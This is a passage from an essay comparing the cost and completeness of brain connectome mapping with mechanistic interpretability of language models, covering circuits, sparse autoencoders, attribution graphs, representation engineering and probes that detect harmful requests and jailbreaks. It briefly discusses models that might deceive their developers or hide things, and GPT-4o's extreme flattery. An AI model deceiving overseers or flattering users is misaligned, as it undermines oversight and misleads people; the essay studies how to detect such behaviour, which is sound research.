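$30,000,000 ÷ 70,000,000 = $0.43 a neuron

This is 233 times cheaper than the zebrafish, so the cost would have to fall by a larger factor than it has since 1986, and for neurons that are harder to trace. That may be possible, because automation can remove a cost almost entirely instead of gradually reducing it. But even free proofreading would not be enough, because Wellcome's estimate for imaging alone is seven to ten times the $30 million. Payne says light microscopes could do the imaging for a tenth of the price, or $20–30 million. That would still use most or all of the budget and leave almost nothing for segmentation or proofreading.

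Costs have fallen mainly because people do less of the work. They traced every fibre in the worm, corrected software's tracing in the fly, and may soon check only a small part of it in the mouse. The cost of interpreting artificial networks might fall similarly if software can also take over the slow part of that work.

Imaging costs have not fallen in the same way. The estimated cost of photographing a mouse brain with electron microscopes rose from under $100 million in 2014 to $200–300 million in 2023. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an advanced instrument costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay, notes that scanning a brain four times as fast takes roughly four times as many microscopes, workers and rooms. Better software can extract more information from each image, but people still have to prepare and photograph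 every part of the tissue.

Recording the neurons' activity is even harder to scale up. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, little more than 1% of the brain, and are too slow to detect individual spikes. Stored slices can be imaged over several years, but activity has to be recorded while the animal is alive, and light can't reach the deeper parts of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this limit to last for the foreseeable future. A complete mouse map would therefore include recordings of only a small part of the brain, whereas the researchers who mapped the cubic millimetre recorded most of its excitatory neurons before slicing it.

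## Attempts at complete maps of artificial networks, 2020 to 2026

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, which they cannot do in a mouse brain, but they lack an account of what the units do. Since 2020, several teams have tried to build such an account from the bottom up, first for small groups of units and later for commercial language models.

### Wheels, windows and cars

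Barez and colleagues trace the modern effort to the Circuits research programme, which Chris Olah and colleagues launched in 2020. Olah's group, then at OpenAI, studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with roughly 10,000 units. They sorted the thousand or so units in its first five layers into families, such as edge and curve detectors, and then read the weights to see how earlier units fed into later ones. For example, one unit detected cars by combining excitation from a window detector at the top of the picture and a wheel detector at the bottom.

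People found this explanation of the car unit without much computing power. They mainly needed time to look at units and weights.

In the layer after the car unit, the network spread its car signal over several units that mainly detected dogs. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations, so that one unit contributes to many concepts. If so, even a carefully compiled list of what each unit does will be confusing, because individual units don't correspond to individual concepts.

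### A complete map of a network that adds

The best example of a complete bottom-up map comes from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 wraps around to 37.

The network was a transformer, the design behind modern language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process it at each position. This one had one layer of each kind and, going by its dimensions, about 225,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began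 to get nearly all of the others right, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

The algorithm it had learned has four steps.

1. Turn each number into an angle. The network does this at five "key frequencies" (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, each hour is worth 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. Leaving out whole turns, 100 becomes 140.2 degrees and 50 becomes 70.1 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
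2. Add the angles. The attention and MLP layers do this by multiplying the cosines and sines, using a rule from school trigonometry:

   cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

Here that gives (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86, which is the cosine of 210.3 degrees. A similar rule gives the sine.
3. Compare the total with every possible answer from 0 to 112. An answer's score is the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. At frequency 14, the angle for 37 is also 210.3 degrees, so the difference is zero and 37 gets the maximum score of 1.
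4. Add up each answer's scores from all five frequencies and choose the answer with the highest sum.

The fourth step is necessary because a single frequency leaves near-ties. At frequency 14, the angle for 45 is only 3.2 degrees away from the angle for 37, so 45 scores almost as well. The other frequencies separate them. If all five count equally, which is a simplification, the scores are:

| Frequency | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
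|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Nanda and colleagues found that the formula from steps 3 and 4 captured 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and that using the formula in place of the real outputs improved the predictions. As the account predicted, the network depended on the five key frequencies. Removing them reduced it to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

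The analysis also explained the grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network performed with only the key frequencies and how well it performed without them. Both measures changed gradually long before the test scores suddenly improved, revealing progress that the scores alone could not show. The network had been building the algorithm while it still relied on memorised answers, and its performance jumped when training removed those answers.

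This project had two advantages that larger ones lack. The network was small (GPT-3 has nearly 800,000 times as many weights), and mathematicians already understood addition on a circle, so the researchers could recognise the trigonometry when they saw it. Very little of what a language model does is already understood in this way.

A map of one network may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how later researchers changed the training settings and got networks that did modular addition with different circuits. The paper argues that these circuits implement one abstract algorithm. Even so, someone who wanted the details of a second network would have to analyze its weights, whereas worm biologists could use one wiring diagram for practically every worm.

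### One step of one task in Chinchilla

The first serious test on a large language model came later in 2023, when *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* examined how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, answered multiple-choice questions. The study covered only how the model matched the right answer to its letter, for example "Paris" to option C, and not how it arrived at "Paris".

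The standard methods worked at this scale and identified a small set of MLPs and attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) that produced the letter. The researchers could also simplify what some of these heads computed without hurting performance on ordinary questions. The simplified heads seemed to represent something like "the Nth item in a list".

When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random labels, this explanation only partly accounted for what the heads did. The project reportedly took months and produced a partial account of the last step of one task. This is a much more discouraging precedent for mapping a whole model than anything in the worm's history. White and Southgate worked slowly, but they didn't have to redo the neurons they had already traced.

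### Sparse autoencoders

By then, many researchers had decided to look for better parts to study than individual units. If concepts are hard to identify because superposition spreads them over many units, it might be possible to recover them as features, each a direction in the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find such directions by representing each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

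It has two stages. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, replacing any negative result with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. Training adjusts both stages to minimise

(squared error of the rebuilt activations) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. (Each direction has length 1 here, so the autoencoder can't cheat by using tiny strengths and long directions.)

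Suppose a model has only two units, with activations 3 and 4. The dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations perfectly as 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, for a total strength of 7, or as 5 of the third feature alone, for a total of 5. The penalty favours the second option, which is what we want if the third feature stands for a real concept.

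The penalty also makes feature strengths come out too low, a known fault called shrinkage. With λ = 1, setting the third feature to 4.5 instead of 5 reduces the autoencoder's total loss further, because the error rises by only 0.25 while the penalty falls by 0.5.

The AI company Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time. Many features had an obvious meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and most did not closely match any single unit in the model.

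Some features also had the effects that their labels implied. One was active on computer code that adds numbers. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to be strongly active while Claude read a program that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude said the output was 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. This shows that the feature can be used to control Claude's output, and it is also decent evidence that the feature plays the role its label suggests.

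### How much the dictionaries left out

The makers of a connectome can measure how much they missed. The male fly's map, for instance, identifies the neurons on both sides of 40.1% of detected connections. Templeton and colleagues could not calculate a similar percentage for their dictionaries, because nobody knows how many features Claude has, but they report several signs that the dictionaries were far from complete.

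The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), which left about 12 million active features.

Templeton and colleagues also looked for concepts that they knew the model had. Claude could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. By their rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, roughly 80 times as many as they had. A combination of features may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for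 large cities and another for New York State could together pick out New York City. But someone who searched the dictionary for a rare concept, perhaps a dangerous one, could easily find no feature for it.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) reported that the features it found were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of the full set, even in the one layer it studied. It estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing than training the model had. This is probably the field's most important estimate of the computing a complete map would need, at least with the methods of 2024. The paper concluded that the field needed much more efficient algorithms.

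The number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, whereas a worm has 302 neurons no matter who counts them. This is a deeper difficulty, and better algorithms might not fix it. The smallest of the three dictionaries had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. It isn't clear which of these is the right list, or whether there is one. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective is only a proxy for interpretability, which they had no sure way to measure.

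### Storage and computing

Templeton and colleagues did not publish the total computing cost of their dictionaries, and Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind were more open. In *Gemma Scope*, they released autoencoders for every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (the names give the number of weights in billions), and for some layers of the 27B version. They did so partly because the high cost of training a full set was keeping researchers outside industry from using the method.

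Google DeepMind estimated that Gemma Scope used more than a fifth of the computing needed to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. That is about 16 times the size of the data for the cubic millimetre of human cortex. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, needed about 110 petabytes of storage. It covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

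These are large numbers for a research project, but the stored activations are easier to replace than images of a brain. A researcher can regenerate deleted activations by running the model again, but can't recreate a particular slice of mouse cortex.

Smaller dictionaries can be quite cheap. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, estimate the computing needed to train a related tool, described below, on the Gemma 2 models. A version with 2 million features for the 2B model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a standard AI chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,844. At an assumed $3 an hour, those come to

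210 × $3 = $630

3,844 × $3 ≈ $11,500

The worm's map cost about $5 million. An incomplete parts list for a medium-sized language model costs very little by the standards of connectomics, but a complete one might cost more than anyone would pay.

### How to build an attribution graph

A dictionary lists a model's features, but to find circuits, researchers also need to know how those features affect each other. In 2025, Anthropic addressed this with the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from one particular prompt to its next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares the method to making a wiring diagram of a brain and uses it to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

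Ameisen and colleagues build the graph as follows.

1. Train a replacement for the MLPs. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations it is given. A transcoder instead takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, using a few features at a time, so it imitates a step of the computation. In Anthropic's version, a feature can contribute to every later layer as well as its own.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record which features are active.
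3. Patch the differences. Wherever the replacement's output differs from the real model's, add an "error node" that supplies exactly the missing amount. Keep the attention patterns, which determine where the model looks for information, fixed at their real values.
4. Draw the connections. The strength of each one is the activity of the first feature multiplied by its weight onto the second. Because of the fixed attention patterns, a feature's total input is simply the sum of its incoming connections.
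5. Prune the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. Label what is left. A person looks at the texts that activate each feature, names it, and groups similar features together.
7. Test the result by suppressing or boosting groups of features in the original model.

In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment shows that the model used the intermediate step, though a direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributed.

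### What the graphs showed about addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also add, but its method looks much messier than the small network's. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the rough size of the answer while others work out its last digit. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The rough estimate and the last digit together give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98 with high confidence, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit.

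Researchers could check each addition feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Going only by examples of ordinary text, they had mislabelled some "6 plus 9" features as "the sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues wonder how much worse their labels must be for something like refusing a harmful request, where nobody can lay out every possible input in a grid.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to go beyond single prompts. The weights between features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they form what the researchers call a "connectome" of the replacement model. In practice, most of it was about as hard to read as the worm's nerve ring. Millions of features share the same channels, so many pairs of features have large weights between them but are never active together, and those weights have no effect. The researchers got a readable diagram for addition by including only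 features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums.

### A quarter of prompts, a few hours each

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this figure is an impression rather than a measurement. Even on those prompts, they found only a small part of what the model was doing. They chose the published examples from these successes.

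Some failures came from the error nodes. The largest replacement for Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The error was 11.5% for a smaller research model with 18 layers. The researchers removed the easiest cases from a set of test prompts, and on half of the rest, the smaller model's replacement, run without any patching, chose the same next token as the original. Haiku refused a prompt that used scrambled spelling to request malicious software, but the researchers couldn't trace why because nearly everything on the scrambled words was an error node.

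Attention caused other failures. When asked which year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph attributed this answer only to a feature that marks the text after "(B)". It left out how the model had picked that option, the step the Chinchilla researchers had focused on. Ameisen and colleagues found some "correct answer" features by hand, but much of their account of how these work is conjecture. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs with a way to explain attention patterns.

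The graphs can also be wrong about the original model, because the replacement model may compute the same output differently. When the researchers switched off features in the original model, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another matched the effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they compared larger sets of changes in the two models, the results were similar one layer later and became less similar over the following layers.

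Then there is the labour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. We can compare this with proofreading the FlyWire brain, which took about 66,000 hours. If "a few" means three,

66,000 ÷ 3 = 22,000 prompts.

The fly researchers spent those hours producing a map of the brain that can be used to answer any question about that fly's wiring. The same hours spent on attribution graphs would yield partial accounts of 22,000 short prompts, and perhaps a quarter of those accounts would be satisfying. A widely used language model receives that many prompts in very little time. Researchers would not choose prompts at random, however, and a mechanism found on one prompt often appears on others.

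Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces the graphs for popular open models. Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then published replications and extensions of the method, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. This makes it unlikely that the graphs work only on Anthropic's models, though it doesn't by itself reduce the hours the method requires.

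### Networks trained to be readable

Another way to reduce the work is to train a network that is easier to read. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not need.

The remaining circuits were small enough to follow by eye. In one task, the model had to close quoted text in code with the right kind of quotation mark. One unit detected a quotation mark, and another indicated whether it was single or double. An attention head used the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

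This fits Lappalainen and colleagues' finding that sparsely connected networks are easier to predict from their wiring.

At a given size, a model with fewer connections predicts text less well. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so a company would be unlikely to train its main product this way. Making the models bigger improved the trade-off between capability and readability, but they had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models may be more useful for research, since a circuit that is clear in one gives researchers something to look for in an ordinary model. The OpenAI group also had early results from linking sparse models to existing ordinary ones, which would matter more if the links held up at scale.

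### The change of aims in 2025

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had pursued the bottom-up approach itself: its leader, Neel Nanda, had reverse-engineered the addition network, and the team had built Gemma Scope. But in March 2025 the team announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders, after simple probes had detected harmful requests better. In December it said that it had turned from complete reverse-engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability.

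Under the new approach, the team starts from a problem that matters for safety, such as finding out whether a model is hiding something. It chooses a task where it can measure success, and tries the simplest method first. The team argued partly that this gives better evidence of progress, because a researcher can test whether a method helps with a task but can spend years refining a dictionary without knowing whether it is getting closer to the truth. The team also thought that a partial understanding would often be enough. It kept its old tools, and Google released Gemma Scope 2 that same month.

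Gao replied by defending the ambitious aim. He argued that when two explanations of a model's behaviour predict the same outputs, as they might if the model were deliberately deceiving its developers, researchers can tell them apart only by studying its mechanism. He also expected real understanding to carry over to future models better than methods tuned to current ones. He thought critics had overlooked steady progress towards simpler circuits that passed stricter tests.

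The two sides disagree more about what to do next than about what has been done. Neither claims that anyone has a complete map of a large language model. The Google DeepMind team wants prediction and control soon, and accepts explanation where it helps with those. Gao wants explanation for its own sake and as a safeguard when good predictions might be misleading. His point about deception is a strong argument that a complete map would be valuable, but it doesn't show that anyone has the resources to make one. His best evidence that such a map is feasible comes from sparse models that are far weaker than the models people worry about.

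Both programmes were still active in late 2026. Barez and colleagues list "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate research orientations and include incompleteness and difficulty scaling among the field's open problems. They also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can catch the failures that ordinary testing misses.

A third orientation on their list, automated interpretability, has AI systems do the labelling and tracing. It is meant to reduce the hours of human work, as automated proofreading does in connectomics. Templeton and colleagues used Claude to describe features in 2024. A year later, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so that comparison is probably out of date. But better labels would not recover the activity that the dictionaries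 leave out, and someone would still have to check the labels.

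## Population-level methods for artificial networks, 2023 to 2026

Simple probes are a population-level method, and they led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. Researchers had used probes for years before *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) combined them with steering and gave the combination a name and a rationale.

Zou and colleagues took their rationale from neuroscience. They adopted Barack and Krakauer's two views, matched mechanistic interpretability to the Sherringtonian view, and wrote that the Hopfieldian view had no counterpart yet in machine learning. They also borrowed vocabulary, calling their texts "stimuli" and their basic method "linear artificial tomography", after brain scanning.

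Researchers also borrowed standards of evidence. Reading a concept from activations shows only a correlation. To show that the activity matters, a researcher has to boost or suppress it and see the behaviour change, remove it and see performance fall, or restore it and see performance recover.

### From four statements to a direction

The method starts with pairs of texts that differ as little as possible except in the concept of interest. For truthfulness, the researcher prompts the model to consider how truthful a statement is, ends the prompt just before the answer, and records the activations at that point. For a behaviour such as lying, the researcher runs the same text with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be dishonest.

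Suppose a model has only two units and gives these activations:

| Statement | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 2 | 9 | 8.4 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | 0 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Gold is a metal (true) | 8 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Gold is a gas (false) | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |

Neither unit separates true from false by itself. Unit 1 is higher for the false statement about gold than for the true one about Paris, and unit 2 makes the opposite mistake. But subtracting false from true within each pair gives (2, 4) and (4, 4), which average (3, 4). That arrow has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1:

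v = (0.6, 0.8)

To use v as a probe, multiply each activation by the matching number and add:

score = 0.6 × (unit 1) + 0.8 × (unit 2)

Both true statements now score at least 8 and both false ones at most 4. The halfway point between the two averages is 5.7. A new statement with activations (5, 5) scores 7, so it counts as true.

Researchers can steer a model with v by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running. Adding 5v, or (3, 4), to the activations for "Gold is a gas" changes them from (4, 0) to (7, 4) and raises the score from 2.4 to 7.4. The later layers then receive activations that resemble those for a true statement. Researchers can also subtract exactly as much of v as is present, which brings the score to zero and removes whatever information the direction carried.

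This version uses the difference in means. Zou and colleagues more often used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the paired differences vary most, so it doesn't require labels showing which statement in each pair was true.

Zou and colleagues tested the result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The standard test selects the offered answer to which a model assigns the highest probability, and three sizes of the Llama 2 chat model averaged 32% on it. Selecting the answer with the highest truthfulness score instead gave 57% to 61%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. They concluded that the models often represent the right answer internally but give a different one.

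Asking a model how truthful each answer is narrows the advantage of reading its activations. For the largest model, asking raised accuracy from 30% to 59%, and reading activations added another 7 to 11 points. For the middle-sized model, the two methods did about equally well. *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a blog post, makes a related complaint that a popular account of the work overstated its advance over ordinary linear probes, which were already well known.

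### The cost of a direction

Zou and colleagues typically needed between 5 and 128 examples. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 144 for each concept and put the cost of generating each one at under $0.00006:

144 × $0.00006 = $0.00864

The examples for one concept therefore cost less than a cent, so examples for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. Finding a difference in means also takes little computing, because it requires no training, only one run of the model on each example and two averages. Training Gemma Scope took far more computing, but it produced large dictionaries for many layers rather than one direction.

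Most of the human work is making sure the examples differ only in the intended way. Steering also requires choosing a strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and had a language model judge the results, so this step took little labour.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the Google DeepMind test, in which the task was to decide whether a user wanted something harmful, even when the request came with a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training). They made the task harder by placing some harmful texts inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words. They trained their probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data.

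They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. (In the example above, v scores 1 at telling true from false, and each unit alone scores 0.75.)

An ordinary probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. A probe limited to a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features could fit them but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a few meaningful features seemed less likely to pick up quirks of the training data.

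They also trained an ordinary probe on activations reconstructed by Gemma Scope's autoencoder. It scored about 0.95 on the new prompts, 0.048 lower than the probe on the real activations. So the autoencoder had lost some of the information that revealed harmful intent.

Other tests gave mostly similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on some individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent gain. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes promising results that kept disappearing once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues mention an exception, a study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse.

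Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, questioned what the harmful-intent test had measured. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a classifier limited to a few of them. He also thought that using a probe purely as a classifier, without examining its direction, isn't really interpretability. Neel Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

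Marks is right that the test provides little evidence about whether a complete map would be valuable. But a company that wants to catch harmful requests has good reason to use the probe.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues compared more methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts from Gemma Scope's list of labelled features. In the detection task, each method had to recognise text that contained the concept. In the steering task, it had to make the model include the concept in its answers while still following instructions and writing fluently. A language model rated concept inclusion, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 2 each. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

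| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Zou and colleagues' tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
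| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

For detection, the difference in means and the probe clearly beat the sparse autoencoder. Most of the gap came from choosing the autoencoder's features by their published labels, and choosing them with the same examples the other methods used nearly closed it. A word-counting classifier that used no model internals did about as well.

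The steering results are worse for representation engineering. Ordinary prompting beat every method that changes activations. Zou and colleagues' tomography and the probe both did worse than the sparse autoencoder. The comparison may be unfair to tomography, because Wu and colleagues paired their examples at random, while Zou and colleagues had found that tomography works better with closely matched pairs. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, did much better, so directions can steer well when they are trained to steer.

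A probe's direction can detect a concept well but steer the model badly, because the best direction for detection may include units unrelated to the concept. Suppose unit 1 reflects both truth and sentence length, while unit 2 reflects only length. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel length, so its direction is (1, −1). True and false statements differ on average only in unit 1, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Steering with the probe's direction would also change unit 2 needlessly.

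### Better-chosen features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) later reported that most of the gap in steering performance that AxBench had found for sparse autoencoders closes if researchers choose features by their effect on the model's output. Researchers usually choose features by the texts that activate them, which turned out to be a poor guide to how well the features steer.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the AxBench scoring but relabelled the features by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, features still steered Gemma 2 9B less well than prompting did, but about as well as LoRA, which had scored around 0.6 on that model in AxBench.

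This is an improvement, though the tests were not quite the same. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas AxBench had tested a random sample of concepts. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. Their method requires labelled examples, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

The results have not settled whether sparse autoencoders steer models better than population-level methods do. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) still says that steering with sparse autoencoders has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings, and uses the difference in means instead. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) combines the two approaches. It reports that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tend to steer about equally well, so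 a probe can help researchers find features that the usual selection misses.

Sparse autoencoders and linear probes can be combined because they are more alike than the debate between them suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen describe a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. Both methods produce directions across many units, and they differ mainly in whether a person names the concept before or after the search. None of these tests compares a population-level method with a complete bottom-up map, because nobody has such a map of a language model.

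### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against bottom-up work

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote the AI Frontiers commentary that supplies the fourth premise of the argument from precedent. They say that none of the findings from a decade and a half of interpretability research has held up over time, and they give five examples. Hendrycks is also the last-named author of *Representation Engineering*.

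- Feature visualisation, from 2015, generates images that strongly activate a chosen unit. The images are often hard to interpret, and many units respond to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most. A 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
- In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a unit in the language model BERT. The pattern vanished when they used another dataset.
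- The Chinchilla study took months and gave only a partial explanation.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

They recommend scaling down the resources for mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will not work.

The list mixes different kinds of research. Saliency maps relate inputs to outputs and don't try to identify a network's parts. Barez and colleagues classify them separately from mechanistic methods, as do Zou and colleagues, who also list feature visualisation separately. The remaining examples are fair, but they cover less than a decade and a half, since the Circuits programme began in 2020.

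The AI Frontiers newsletter version of the commentary says that Google DeepMind deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, while the main site version correctly says that it deprioritised only sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were not giving up even on sparse autoencoders, which they still found useful for exploration.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's strongest evidence for working from the top down is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They infer that individual parts reveal much less than how the parts are organised. But the chip Jonas and Kording studied also kept working when they removed any one of many transistors, and engineers can still explain it from its parts. Many of those transistors may have been idle, which is less likely for a whole layer, so the comparison shows only that a system's ability to survive damage doesn't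 rule out explaining it through its circuits.

They also judge the two approaches by different standards, bottom-up research by whether it explains a model and representation engineering by whether it controls one. A truthfulness direction doesn't explain how a model works out what is true, so it also fails the first test. Bottom-up research has also produced some control. For example, researchers changed a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by replacing the features for Texas.

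*SAE vs. RepE*, a discussion of the commentary, cites that experiment as a reason to keep both methods. One participant noticed a weakness in a version that replaced Texas with China. The researchers had multiplied the Texas features by −2 instead of setting them to zero, which suggests that the features did not cleanly separate the concepts.

Neither approach has a strong record in safety so far. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field with examples of analysis that led to better models. In 2013, for example, a method for showing what image networks respond to helped researchers design a better network. But Potts, who also worked on AxBench, concedes that interpretability has no safety success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training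 and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to particular circuits or activations, so population-level methods don't seem to have helped either.

### What probes and steering can miss

A probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect, and sometimes it learns something else that happens to fit the examples. Smith and colleagues nearly had this problem. Before they cleaned up their data, one of the sparse autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. When they checked, they found that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions.

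An ordinary probe trained on those prompts could have scored almost perfectly by detecting questions, and researchers could not have learned this from its score. They could learn it from the feature, which had a meaning that a person could check. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem using only probes. Researchers can get a clue by reading the texts that activate a probe most, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports finding similar flaws with simple methods. In this case, though, they found the flaw with the sparse autoencoder, and the probe's excellent final result partly depended on that discovery.

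Better data cannot always solve the problem. Marks gives the example of a model that might report either what it thinks is correct or what it thinks a person believes is correct. The two agree wherever people know the answer, so a probe trained on such cases could learn either. TruthfulQA helps a little because many people believe the wrong answers to its questions. The truthfulness directions did much better there than the standard test, but they still missed about 40% of the questions. Nobody could write the examples needed to tell the two apart for subjects that no human understands.

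A probe can also detect a concept in the activations without the model using that concept. If counting words is enough to detect most of AxBench's concepts, then a probe can detect those concepts in almost any activations that preserve the words. This is why Zou and colleagues wanted to change the activity as well as read it. Barez and colleagues, reviewing years of probing research, likewise warn that the presence of information in a network doesn't by itself show what the network does with it.

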